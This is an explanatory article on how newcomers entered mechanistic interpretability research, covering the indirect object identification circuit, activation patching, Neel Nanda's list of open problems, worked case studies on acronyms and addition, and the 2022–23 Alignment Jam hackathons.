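# Entry routes into interpretability research: problem lists, courses, fellowships and research sprints

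## What a newcomer to interpretability has to learn, and why the field was open to beginners

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training adjusts the network's millions or billions of numerical weights until its outputs are good, but nobody chooses the procedure that the finished weights carry out. Researchers try to recover that procedure by examining and intervening on the network's internals. They often compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where someone tries to get readable source code from machine code. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name to Chris Olah, who first used it in public in 2020 with other researchers at OpenAI. Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which show the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer.

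Since late 2022, many people have started in interpretability research through lists of starter problems, coding courses, mentored fellowships and short research sprints. Some had a result within weeks. A large part of the reason is that beginners can start with a modest set of concepts and one main experimental technique.

### The parts of a language model

Most newcomers work on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary on how likely it is to come next. A fixed formula turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Each position in the text has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 Small, whose weights OpenAI made public in 2019, has 12 layers and a list of 768 numbers for each position.

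A layer's attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives every earlier position an attention weight, then copies information across in proportion to those weights. Researchers say the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. The rest of the layer consists mainly of neurons, simple units that each compute one number from the residual stream at a single position. All the numbers the network computes while processing an input are its activations. They change from one input to the next, while the network's learned weights stay the same.

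A circuit is a small set of a network's parts that together carry out an identifiable task. The induction head, a much-studied component of such circuits, is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern by finding what followed the current token when it appeared earlier.

Neurons have been harder to interpret than attention heads, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. From 2023, researchers tried to separate the features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split activations into many more features, with only a few active at a time, in the hope that each can be interpreted. The method quickly became popular, but its record is mixed. On one test in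 the benchmark *MIB*, sparse autoencoders gave no better features than the model's ordinary dimensions. A beginner in 2022 didn't need to know any of this, because the field's standard example involves almost only attention heads.

### A worked example: Mary, John and the drink

The example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and UC Berkeley. GPT-2 Small usually assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next token after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI.

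To study this, one needs a number for how well the model does. The usual choice is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive logit difference means that the model gives Mary a higher probability than John, and a difference of d makes Mary e^d times as probable. TransformerLens is an open-source library for reading and editing the internals of GPT-style models. In its *Exploratory Analysis Demo* notebook, GPT-2 Small gave Mary a logit of 18.09 and John 15.35 for a very similar sentence. The difference is 2.74, and e^2.74 is about 15, which is consistent with the probabilities of 70.1 per cent for Mary and 4.5 per cent for John. Subtracting also cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that a name should come next. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56, with the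 right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, striking out any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that do roughly this.

- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and record that the token is a repeat, and where the earlier copy was.
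- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) work at the last word, "to". They fetch that record and use it to turn the next group of heads away from John.
- Name mover heads, also at "to", attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to into the output. With John suppressed, they mostly copy Mary.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and some surprised the researchers. Two "negative" name movers make the right answer less likely. Others are backups. When the team disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because these heads, which had been doing little, took over the copying.

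How good is the explanation? Wang and colleagues switched off every head outside the circuit, replacing its output with an average, and kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. For random choices of heads they did. A deliberate search, however, turned up sets of heads whose removal drove the two apart by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original 3.56. So the account is detailed and incomplete, and the paper is open about that. It did yield a prediction. If the circuit depends on spotting duplicates, a second mention of Mary should confuse it, and after an inserted "Mary had a good day" the model preferred John 23 per cent of the time, up from under 1 per cent. (The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the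 circuit.)

IOI has since become the field's standard exercise for learners. The answer is a single token, so scoring is easy, and the experimenter can freely vary names, places and objects. This is part of why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used it. The circuit is now so familiar that GPT-5 could describe its main heads in a test that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces, although the model wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. Finding the name movers again therefore shows little more than that a learner can use the tools.

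### Activation patching

Activation patching is the technique a beginner most needs. It involves copying activations from one run of a model into another to see which parts of the model cause a behaviour. It requires two prompts that differ in one detail, and three runs.

1. The clean run. Give the model "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and save all its activations. The right answer is Mary.
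2. The corrupted run. Change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes John. The logit difference, still counted as Mary minus John, should now be negative.
3. The patched run. Give the model the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place, say one head's output, overwrite the activation with the one saved from the clean run. Let the rest of the computation proceed and read off the logit difference.

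If the patched run swings back towards Mary, the activation at that place carried information that matters. A score puts the swing on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the clean logit difference is 3, the corrupted one is −3 and the patched one is 1.5. The score is (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so the patch closed three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean result. The score is below 0 if the patch pushes the logit difference below its corrupted value, and above 1 if it pushes it past its clean value. With these numbers, a score of 0.5 would mean a logit difference of 0, so the model would give the two names equal probability.

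The TransformerLens notebook carries this out on eight prompts, with a clean average of 3.55 and a corrupted average of −3.55. The averages are opposite because the corrupted set is the same eight sentences with the pairs swapped. The notebook patches the residual stream at one layer and position at a time, which takes 180 runs for 12 layers and 15 tokens. In the resulting grid, only the repeated name in the second clause matters in the early layers, and only the final "to" matters in the late layers. The change happens around layers 7 and 8, the same two layers where Wang and colleagues had found the S-inhibition heads.

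Nanda's *Attribution Patching* points out that such a grid shows where the information sits but not what the model computes with it. A different circuit that first moved the subject's name to the end of the sentence and then compared it with the others would produce the same grid. The direction of patching also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary. If two heads must both work, the first test misses them because restoring either one alone doesn't restore the behaviour. The second test misses heads that can substitute for each other, as the backup name movers do, because the behaviour survives when only one is broken.

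The details of a patching experiment can also change its result. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) searched for the IOI heads by patching one head at a time. They compared two ways of corrupting the prompt, swapping the name for another or adding random noise to it, and the two methods identified different sets of heads. When measured by logit difference, each method found only one of the three name movers. Wang and colleagues had found all three through much manual inspection and path patching, a finer method that changes a head's effect on one chosen target and leaves its other effects alone. Stricter tests of a whole hypothesis, such as causal scrubbing, also exist. A newcomer can run a patching sweep on the first day but needs longer to learn what conclusions the results support.

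### Why a first project was cheap

Compute cost beginners almost nothing, because they could download GPT-2 Small and study it without training a model. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who wrote much of the field's teaching material, advised in *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* that a free online notebook was enough for models up to GPT-2 Medium. He added that simple experiments on small models should take minutes, where ordinary machine learning often takes hours or days. A person without a budget could therefore try an idea, see that it was wrong and try another in the same morning. In patching experiments, each patch takes one run of the model, so testing every head in GPT-2 Small at every position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs. The same sweep over a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, the largest model of that family, takes 120,000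 runs of a much bigger model, and Nanda proposed a faster approximation for such cases.

The background knowledge required was also limited for a technical research field. Nanda and Smith, in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, ask for linear algebra, basic probability and calculus, Python, and PyTorch, the standard software library for building neural networks. They want a deep grasp of the core ideas of linear algebra and of the transformer, and they suggest testing the latter by filling in a template to write a working GPT-2. They think people "wildly overestimate" the core skills required. However, they were writing to encourage readers, and the guide is their own estimate, with no figures on how people who followed it fared. *Concrete Steps* is more cautious about the next stage. It calls important original research very hard as a first project without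 mentorship and tells beginners to aim at learning.

Working code made the field even easier to enter. One notebook takes a reader from an empty file to the outline of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, using code meant to be copied into other projects. It accurately shows how quickly suggestive evidence can arrive, but it makes research look easier than it is, since its author admits to skimping on rigour and knowing the answer in advance.

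The literature was also thin enough that a beginner could read most of the well-known papers in a few weeks and still find simple questions that nobody had tried to answer. *200 COP in MI*, part of Nanda's list of open problems, describes a field too young to have an established toolkit or an agreed standard of evidence. With so few settled results, almost any careful look at a model might turn up something new, but there was no dependable way to tell a finding from a mistake. According to Nanda, the most common error among junior researchers was giving an elaborate explanation for behaviour that has a simple one.

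The literature was also larger than it looked. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that a separate community in natural language processing had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016, with its own workshop from 2018, and that the newer group often reinvented its methods and rediscovered its findings. They note that the reading lists in popular tutorials tended to start with work from 2021 or 2022. If they are right, some of what looked unexplored to beginners had already been studied under another name.

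### Getting in before late 2022

Before there were organised routes into the field, entry depended mostly on personal contacts or being hired. The early work appeared in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that Olah and others published in the online journal Distill from March 2020 to April 2021. They were trying to understand InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, neuron by neuron. Outsiders could propose articles in the thread's open Slack channel, where small projects might also be available to anyone who asked, but the earlier contributors decided what the thread included. Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic. A timeline by Wiegreffe (2024) dates their turn to language models to December 2021 and their report on induction heads to March 2022.

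Nanda entered the field by a route typical of the time. Introducing Nanda on a podcast, Filan (2023) lists a Cambridge degree, several research internships (one with Filan) and then a job at Anthropic with Olah. Few people could follow that path, and the field stayed small for some time. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) still described it as small, though growing quickly.

### The four kinds of entry route

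Outsiders lacked a question worth asking, the skill to work on it, someone to tell them whether the answer held up, and a reason to finish, but they seldom lacked equipment. Each kind of entry route mainly supplies one of the four things they lacked.

Problem lists give newcomers questions to work on. Someone who knows the field writes down problems nobody has yet tried and guesses how hard each one is, and anyone may pick one up. Courses teach skills through exercises with known answers, so learners can check their work before trying problems without them. Fellowships pair newcomers with an experienced researcher who can spot a bad explanation early, but mentors' time is scarce, so fellowships have to turn people away. In a research sprint, participants must produce a result within a fixed period, from a weekend to a month, so they have to choose a small problem. For one such event, Nanda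 condensed the advice for beginners into the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, with the stated hope that readers might "maybe" do something useful in a weekend.

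## Neel Nanda's list of 200 open problems (December 2022)

*200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a series of blog posts that Neel Nanda began publishing in December 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where many AI safety researchers post their work. Nanda wrote it mainly for newcomers to the field who wanted an idea of where to start. The series consists of the getting-started guide *Concrete Steps*, an introduction, and nine posts, each on one area of research.

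Each of the nine posts explains the motivation for an area and what looks most promising in it, then gives tips, links to resources and finally a list of problems. The tips are often specific. For small models trained on arithmetic or sorting, Nanda tells readers to copy training code from an existing demo, and to check that the next smallest model can't already do the task before they analyse the one they have. Most readers didn't have a supervisor to give them this kind of advice, which normally comes in the first week of a project.

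Each problem has a difficulty rating:

- A is a good beginner problem. After some preparation, it should take a few days to two weeks.
- B is approachable for beginners but substantial, and needs at least several weeks.
- C is harder or vaguer, about the size of a two-to-three-month internship project. Nanda advised people who were just starting to avoid these.
- D is exciting and ambitious but only a rough idea, so that working out what the project is would be a large part of the job.

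Nanda called the difficulty ratings "very rough subjective guesses" and gave some problems a range, such as B–C, when they had an easy version and a hard one. A star marked the problems Nanda found exciting. Because difficulty and interest were marked separately, a beginner could look for a starred problem rated A.

Nanda favoured concrete problems on which it would be easiest to make progress. In the introduction, Nanda notes that this leaves out many important but less concrete directions, and advises people with research experience to ask for a fuller view. Small models trained on algorithmic tasks were among the easiest material, and Nanda considered them a great place to practise, but was generally less excited about that area than about some of the others.

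Beginners could still contribute to the science by working on simple problems. By Nanda's count, researchers understood only about three circuits in real language models well. Nanda thought it plausible that the field should have at least 20 varied examples before it focused too hard on automated methods, because researchers need known circuits to test new methods against. A newcomer who explained one more small behaviour would add an example, even if the behaviour itself was of little interest.

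### What the 339 entries ask for

A volunteer, Jay Bailey, soon put the problems from the posts into a spreadsheet so that people could sort them by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work. Another volunteer, Kunvar, later made a version with filters, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It has 339 rows, compared with the advertised 200, largely because it lists related questions separately. For example, four rows cover how attention-only models with three or four layers differ from those with two, each with a different suggestion for where to look.

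| Area | An example problem | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | Find neurons in a one-layer model that respond to a pair of words | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Circuits in the wild | How does a language model form acronyms? | 5 | 20 | 13 | 0 | 38 |
| Algorithmic problems | How does a tiny model sort a list? | 9 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 33 |
| Superposition | What happens in a toy model if some features are much rarer than others? | 6 | 15 | 20 | 4 | 45 |
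| Training dynamics | Does a known circuit appear suddenly during training? | 6 | 23 | 8 | 1 | 38 |
| Techniques and tools | When does activation patching mislead? | 10 | 33 | 14 | 2 | 59 |
| Image models | Do image generators have neurons for artistic styles? | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | How does a small agent play Pong? | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Learned features | Which neurons respond to LaTeX commands? | 25 | 32 | 6 | 0 | 63 |
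| Total | | 64 | 169 | 91 | 15 | 339 |

Half of the rows have a B, and about a fifth have an A. These counts are approximate because the table inconsistently reduces Nanda's ranges to single letters. Problems 1.1 and 3.17 were both B–C in Bailey's spreadsheet, but the later version lists 1.1 as B and 3.17 as C.

Of the 64 A problems, 25 are about learned features. Much of the work on these is browsing Neuroscope, Nanda's website showing the texts that most activate each neuron in several language models. No A problems are about image models or reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward), so a beginner who started with an A problem would almost always study a language model or a tiny model trained on an artificial task.

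### A problem taken apart: sorting a short list

Problem 3.1, rated A, is to work out how a small transformer sorts fixed-length lists. In Nanda's example, the model receives a start marker, the numbers 4, 6, 2 and 9, and a middle marker. It must then output 2, 4, 6 and 9, one number at a time.

The newcomer has to train the model, but it is so small that this is fairly easy, and a few lines of code can generate as many example lists as it needs. The task is fully specified, with a known right answer for every list, so the newcomer only has to work out how the model does it. Someone studying a language model often can't say exactly what task the model is performing.

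One can also guess the method in advance. Nanda suggested asking how one would set the weights by hand. Once the model has written 2, it needs the smallest number in the list that is greater than 2. An attention head could attend most to that number in the unsorted list and copy it to the output. A first experiment would be to train a model with one layer and one head, then plot where the head attends at each step. If the guess is right, the plot will show the head attending mostly to 4 when the current number is 2, and mostly to 6 when it is 4.

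A stronger check uses the weights directly. If the lists contain numbers from 0 to 49, there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a current number and a candidate for the next one. Ignoring position, each pair has a single attention score, so the learner can print all the scores as one grid. Each row should peak just to the right of the diagonal, where the candidate is slightly larger than the current number. A learner who finds this pattern has explained the model's choice for every possible list, including those not used in training.

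Bailey's spreadsheet links the problem to a hackathon project, *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, which found almost exactly this. The trained head searched the unsorted list for numbers greater than the current one and gave more weight to the closer ones. The pattern was clearest with a single head, and models with more heads learned more complicated methods. The team had made the task easier by leaving out repeated numbers. With repeats, the current number no longer determines the next one. In the sorted list 4, 4, 6, for example, the first 4 is followed by another 4 and the second by a 6.

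In the hackathon, judges ranked MatthewBaggins's entry third for mechanistic interpretability, but twelfth for generality and thirteenth for relevance to machine learning safety. There were only three ratings, but the spread is about what one would expect. A beginner can find a complete answer to a problem this clean, but that answer only explains a model that sorts lists.

Researchers were still studying the task two years later. In *Structure Development in List Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Nasufi (2024) followed such models through training and found that the heads specialised late, in one case by dividing the vocabulary between them. The format was still in use in April 2026, when Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) asked people to reverse-engineer two models that find the largest number in a list. It supplied the trained weights and a starter notebook so that entrants could skip the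 training.

### How many problems people took up

The list also reached newcomers through other routes. The *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* sent hackathon entrants to it and told them they should be able to make progress on any problem rated A and maybe one rated B. Nanda estimated that even the A problems took at least a few days, so for most people progress in a weekend would have meant a good start. Calvin University included the introduction on a course page, next to the IOI paper.

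The spreadsheet and its successor are the closest thing to a record of what followed. Both have one column for finished work, such as posts and papers, and another for drafts and expressions of interest. People left comments to request entries, which the maintainer then added.

In July 2023 a play-money prediction market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), opened with a count of 12 problems with existing work, about 3.5 per cent of 339. At one point traders expected the share to reach 23 per cent by January 2025.

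A later copy of Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, with sign-ups as recent as May 2025, lists finished work for about 19 of its first 98 problems, which cover three whole areas and the start of a fourth. These include 11 of the 33 algorithmic problems, where the right answer was known, and 6 of the 38 problems on circuits in real language models, but none of the 23 on toy language models, the first area on the list. Problems that Nanda rated as easy were finished more often: 8 of the 18 rated A, or a range starting at A, have an entry, compared with 11 of the other 80.

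These entries don't show that the problems were solved. One contributor described a university project as a partial solution. Problem 2.37 is about how larger language models add two-digit numbers, but its entry links to research on a small model trained only to add. The links for problem 3.3 are about a different problem, finding the maximum of a list.

The spreadsheet also omits finished work, probably a good deal of it, because reporting was voluntary. The row on acronyms lists one volunteer from July 2023 and no results, although a paper on the subject appeared at a major conference in 2024. Problem 2.23, on what the negative name movers do outside the IOI task, is also blank, even though the copy-suppression paper from Nanda's fellowship stream was about one of those heads. People who tried a problem, learned something and published nothing left no trace, though Nanda had told readers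 to be happy with that outcome.

Even a complete record of which problems were answered wouldn't show how much research the list caused, since people could have found the same questions elsewhere. Two of the problems correspond to substantial papers and may have led to them, but neither paper credits the list.

### Three-letter acronyms

Problem 2.4 is to explain how a language model produces three-letter acronyms. In Nanda's example, "Ringmaster Friendship Union" should become RFU. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) mostly answered this for GPT-2 Small in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*.

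They started by writing 800 prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which the model should complete with WVZ. They used random nouns because the model might have memorised common acronyms like CPU. Each noun's capital letter also had to be its own token, which was true of only 381 of 6,775 common nouns. The logit difference between the correct letter and the strongest wrong one averaged 2.22, which makes the correct letter about nine times as probable as the wrong one.

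The main experiments patched activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run, to test which parts of the model are necessary. Take the prompt "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", where the next letter should be L. The team corrupted it in three ways:

- Replacing "Lender" with another word did the most damage, and most of the effect ran through four heads in layers 8 to 11. From the last position in the text, these heads attend mainly to the capital letter of the word that comes next in the acronym, and copy it to the output. The team called them letter mover heads.
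- Replacing the letters already written, CK, also did considerable damage. The letter movers use those letters to keep their place.
- Replacing the first two words did less. The model can get the same information more easily from the letters it has already written, and the effect was spread thinly over several heads.

The full circuit has 8 of the model's 144 heads. When García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model did the task slightly better than before. The eleventh head in layer 8 matters most. With all the heads averaged out, the logit difference for the third letter was about −1, and restoring that head raised it to about 2.

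When the model predicts the first letter, it has no earlier letters to show its place. The researchers found a clue to position in the share of attention that goes to the very start of the text. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so this share tends to fall as the text goes on, and a later head can use it as a rough measure of position. Swapping only the positional embeddings, the lists of numbers added to tokens to mark their positions, between the first and third words changed almost nothing. When the researchers swapped the attention shares as well, the model's average prediction for the first letter changed to the third.

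A beginner would recognise nearly all of these methods, including TransformerLens and the logit difference. But the researchers weren't quite beginners. They worked at the University of Alicante, where García-Carrasco held a predoctoral contract, and used a data-centre graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory.

Their paper cites Nanda's software and some of his research, but not the list. They say they chose the task because earlier circuit studies had looked at behaviours involving one predicted token, and an acronym takes three in a row. It is unclear from the paper whether they had seen problem 2.4 or arrived at the same idea independently.

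### Five-digit addition

Nanda gave problem 3.8, on five-digit addition and subtraction, a starred B. The idea came from Nanda's earlier research on grokking, where a model that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule after much more training. One model in that research learned to add five-digit numbers in separate jumps, one for each digit of the answer, and nobody had explained why.

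Quirke (2023), in *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, took up this question at a weekend hackathon, citing the grokking research as the starting point. Quirke proposes that the model learns addition as a set of small tasks. It must add the two digits in each column, ignoring any carry. It must also detect when a column adds up to 10 or more, which sends a carry to the next column, and when a column adds up to exactly 9, because a carry from the right will then pass through.

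Quirke produced a hypothesis in one weekend but ran no experiments. The report describes several that would test the hypothesis, and explains that time pressure and limited knowledge of neural network analysis and TransformerLens had prevented them.

Later that year it became a tested account, with the help of a co-author who worked at Oxford and support from Apart Lab. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a model with one layer and three attention heads on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so it could not have got good results by memorising answers. Each experiment took a few minutes on a modest graphics card in an online notebook.

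A person adds from right to left, but this model has to write the highest digit first. For a digit in the middle of the answer, such as the thousands, each of the three heads handles a different column. One adds the thousands column. Another checks whether the hundreds column adds up to 9, or to 10 or more. The last checks whether the tens column produces a carry. The neurons then combine the three results.

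To test this division of labour, Quirke and Barez replaced one head's output at a time with its average and measured the loss on questions without carries. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right digit, so lower is better. It rose from 0.05 to 3.7 when they replaced the head that does the basic addition, but only to 0.08 when they replaced either of the others. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 95 per cent, and 3.7 to about 2.5 per cent, which is worse than picking one of the ten digits at random. The heads' results can combine in 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 ways, and Quirke and Barez suggest that in the last step the neurons have memorised the right digit for each. They say that they haven't proven this experimentally.

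The account also explains why the model fails on some sums. The model can add 45 and 55. It gets the hundreds digit from the tens column, which adds up to 9, and the units column, which produces a carry. The carry passes through the tens, so the digit is 1. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the hundreds and tens columns both add up to 9, and the carry starts in the units. The model uses only the hundreds and tens to get the thousands digit, so by the algorithm in the paper, it would write 0 instead of 1. Quirke and Barez predicted errors of this kind from their analysis, then found that the model did have a high loss on such questions. This is much better evidence for their account than a plausible description of the heads, because the prediction could have failed.

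These long carries are rare, which may be why the small model never learned to handle them. Only 10 of the 100 digit pairs add up to 9, and 45 add up to 10 or more. The chance that a column adds up to 9 and the one to its right produces a carry is therefore 0.1 × 0.45, or 4.5 per cent. Each further column in the chain divides that chance by ten.

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) dealt with the gap by training two- and three-layer models on extra examples of long carries. Most exceeded 99.999 per cent accuracy on numbers of 5 to 15 digits after less than an hour of training. Across 46 models, the accurate ones shared the same basic circuit, and the researchers ruled out several other plausible mechanisms. Nanda's rating of "at least several weeks" was right in a sense. A weekend was enough for a good guess, but a one-layer account with a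 known gap took longer, and the full problem, including subtraction, needed another paper.

Neither the hackathon report nor the 2023 paper mentions the list. The paper credits the grokking research and thanks the hackathon's organiser. Quirke got the question directly from that research, which had also given Nanda the idea for problem 3.8. Bailey's spreadsheet nevertheless lists Quirke's explanation as existing work in two rows.

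### Nanda's note of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a note to the top of the introduction, describing the list as fairly out of date and no longer recommending it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. Nanda gave the example of sparse autoencoders, which the list doesn't discuss and which Nanda then considered one of the more interesting areas. Nanda hoped to write a second version one day.

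People kept volunteering for the old problems. Among the first 98 rows of the spreadsheet, five sign-ups are dated after the note. One person signed up for five-digit addition in April 2025, on a row that already linked to Quirke's explanation.

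## Weekend hackathons: the Alignment Jams of 2022 and 2023

Some people put their names beside a problem on Nanda's list, which set no deadline, and never posted a result. In a hackathon, everyone has to submit something by the end of the weekend. From 2022, Apart Research, an organisation that recruits and trains AI safety researchers, ran a series of weekend hackathons called Alignment Jams, each on one topic. Two early ones were about interpretability, and Nanda spoke at and judged both. The first ran on 11–13 November 2022, a month before the list came out, and the second on 20–23 January 2023.

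### The format

The November event opened on Friday evening with an introductory talk. Teams of one to six people started work at 7.30 pm Central European Time and had to submit by 2 pm on Sunday. That gave them 42.5 hours, although the organisers advertised 48. Participants in the previous jam had averaged 17 hours of work, according to the announcement, *Join the interpretability research hackathon*. People who couldn't code or had only a few hours to spare were also welcome.

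Teams met online or at local sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. Apart gave them starter code and a list of project ideas, such as reconstructing a network's input from its activations. Nanda introduced them to EasyTransformer, the library later renamed TransformerLens. In January, the Alignment Jam (2023) event page also directed participants to Nanda's 200 problems.

Each team submitted a short report. Participants then had four hours to rate each other's work, starting with five projects the organisers assigned. The criteria on the Alignment Jam (2022) event page were interpretability, novelty, generality, reproducibility and relevance to machine learning safety, which counted double. Nanda and Esben Kran of Apart made the final choice and gave out $2,200 in prizes.

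In November, 147 people signed up, and about 70 of them took part in the 25 submissions. Apart Research's online entry list, *The Interpretability Hackathon*, shows 217 ratings, or nearly nine per entry. The January event had more local sites (11) but only 15 entries.

### What won in November

The judges chose four winners. One team, Lucas Jun Koba Sato, Gabe Mukobi and Mishika Govil, studied the backup name movers in GPT-2's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. They disabled heads in several ways and found that the backups responded similarly each time. They also found backups for the backups, which Nanda called both fascinating and "hilarious". By the end of the weekend, they had not explained why any of these heads respond as they do.

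A team from Israel trained a network to play Connect Four. Mathematicians have solved the game, so the team could search the network's activations for concepts from the known rules for perfect play. They reported finding simple and complex ones, and said this helped them play better against the network. Nanda liked the idea but thought they hadn't made much progress, perhaps because their method for detecting concepts is hard to use.

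Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates tested ROME, a method that changes one fact in a language model by altering the weights of a single layer. After they edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, it completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". They called this problem "loud facts". The existing test for side effects missed it because the test prompts didn't mention the Louvre. The team proposed a harder test and hypothesised that it would catch the problem, but they had not confirmed this by Sunday.

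They later ran that test on three models. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) say in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that they ran the first versions of their experiments at the hackathon. They put the edited statement in front of each test prompt and measured how often the model still preferred the true answer to the inserted one. For GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, ROME's score fell from 0.79 on the old test to 0.33 on the new one. Some of that drop comes from the prompts themselves, since the unedited model's score also fell, though only from 0.83 to 0.63. The new test also changed the ranking of the methods. Simple fine-tuning had tied with ROME on the old test but scored 0.54 on the new one.

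Researchers still disagree about how to measure such side effects. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that in one widely used dataset, the reference answers for only about a third of the test questions matched a Llama 3 model's knowledge before any edit.

### From Foote's report to Neuron to Graph

The remaining winner, Alex Foote, worked alone. The texts that Neuroscope shows for each neuron are long, and most of the words are irrelevant, so Foote wrote a program that removed words as long as the neuron's response stayed about the same. The program then used BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, to replace the remaining words with likely alternatives.

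One neuron responded to a piece of markup from a figure link, ".](bjc201156f1){#fig1", with an activation of 2.90. Changing a digit or the ending left the activation at 2.90. Removing the opening ".]" cut it to 0.04, and replacing the code in brackets with "thumb" cut it to 0.02. These few variants can show a reader more about what activates the neuron than a page of raw examples.

Nanda praised the project and pointed out a mistake. Because later tokens can't affect earlier ones in a GPT-style model, pruning or changing the text after the token with the highest activation reveals nothing about the neuron. Nanda also offered to talk about developing the method into a more robust tool.

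Two papers by Foote, Nanda and colleagues followed in spring 2023. *N2G* presented the method at a workshop, and *Neuron to Graph* gave a longer account. The longer paper's acknowledgements don't mention the hackathon, but the connection is hard to doubt. Foote is the first author, both hackathon judges are co-authors, and the method again prunes examples and varies them with BERT. It also corrects the mistake by discarding everything after the key token.

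For each neuron, the program starts with texts that activate it strongly and does the following:

1. Prune. Find the token with the highest activation and remove all the other text. Then put the preceding tokens back one at a time, nearest first, until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full text.
2. Measure importance. Mask each remaining token in turn and calculate 1 − (activation with the token masked / original activation). If masking a token cuts the activation from 4 to 1, its importance is 0.75.
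3. Vary the text. Ask a small version of BERT for substitutes for each important token, and keep the new texts that still produce at least half the activation.
4. Build the graph. Turn each text into a path that runs backwards from the activating token. Keep the important tokens, replace the others with wildcards, and merge paths where they overlap. At the end of each path, store the activation as a fraction of the neuron's maximum.

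If a neuron fires on "stop" only after "can't" or "don't", its graph has "stop" at the root and a branch for each of the other two words. To predict the neuron's activation on new text, the program looks for "stop", checks the word before it and outputs the stored activation, or 0 if no path matches. Researchers can then score the explanation by comparing its predictions with the neuron's real activations, which they can't easily do with a hunch from reading examples.

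Foote and colleagues built graphs for all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model in about 48 hours on one modest graphics card, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. They used ten of each neuron's top 20 texts to build its graph and the other ten to test it. They counted a neuron as firing if its activation exceeded half its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that occurred, recall is the share of actual firings that the method predicted, and F1 combines the two. For comparison, they built two lookup tables for each neuron. One recorded only which tokens had activated the neuron, and the other also required the same five tokens of context.

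| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | F1, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer | F1, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Single-token lookup | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Lookup with context | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The graphs had the best F1 in every layer, but in the last layer more than half of the firings they predicted didn't happen. Neurons there tend to respond to abstract concepts that many different words can express, and the graphs only match exact tokens. The test was also fairly favorable to the method, because all the texts came from each neuron's strongest examples, so few showed weaker responses, and the model had an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret.

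People can also search the graphs. Foote and colleagues compared them automatically and found 60 pairs of neurons with very similar behaviour. One pair, with a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4, had identical graphs. They suggested that superposition might explain the duplicates, but didn't test this.

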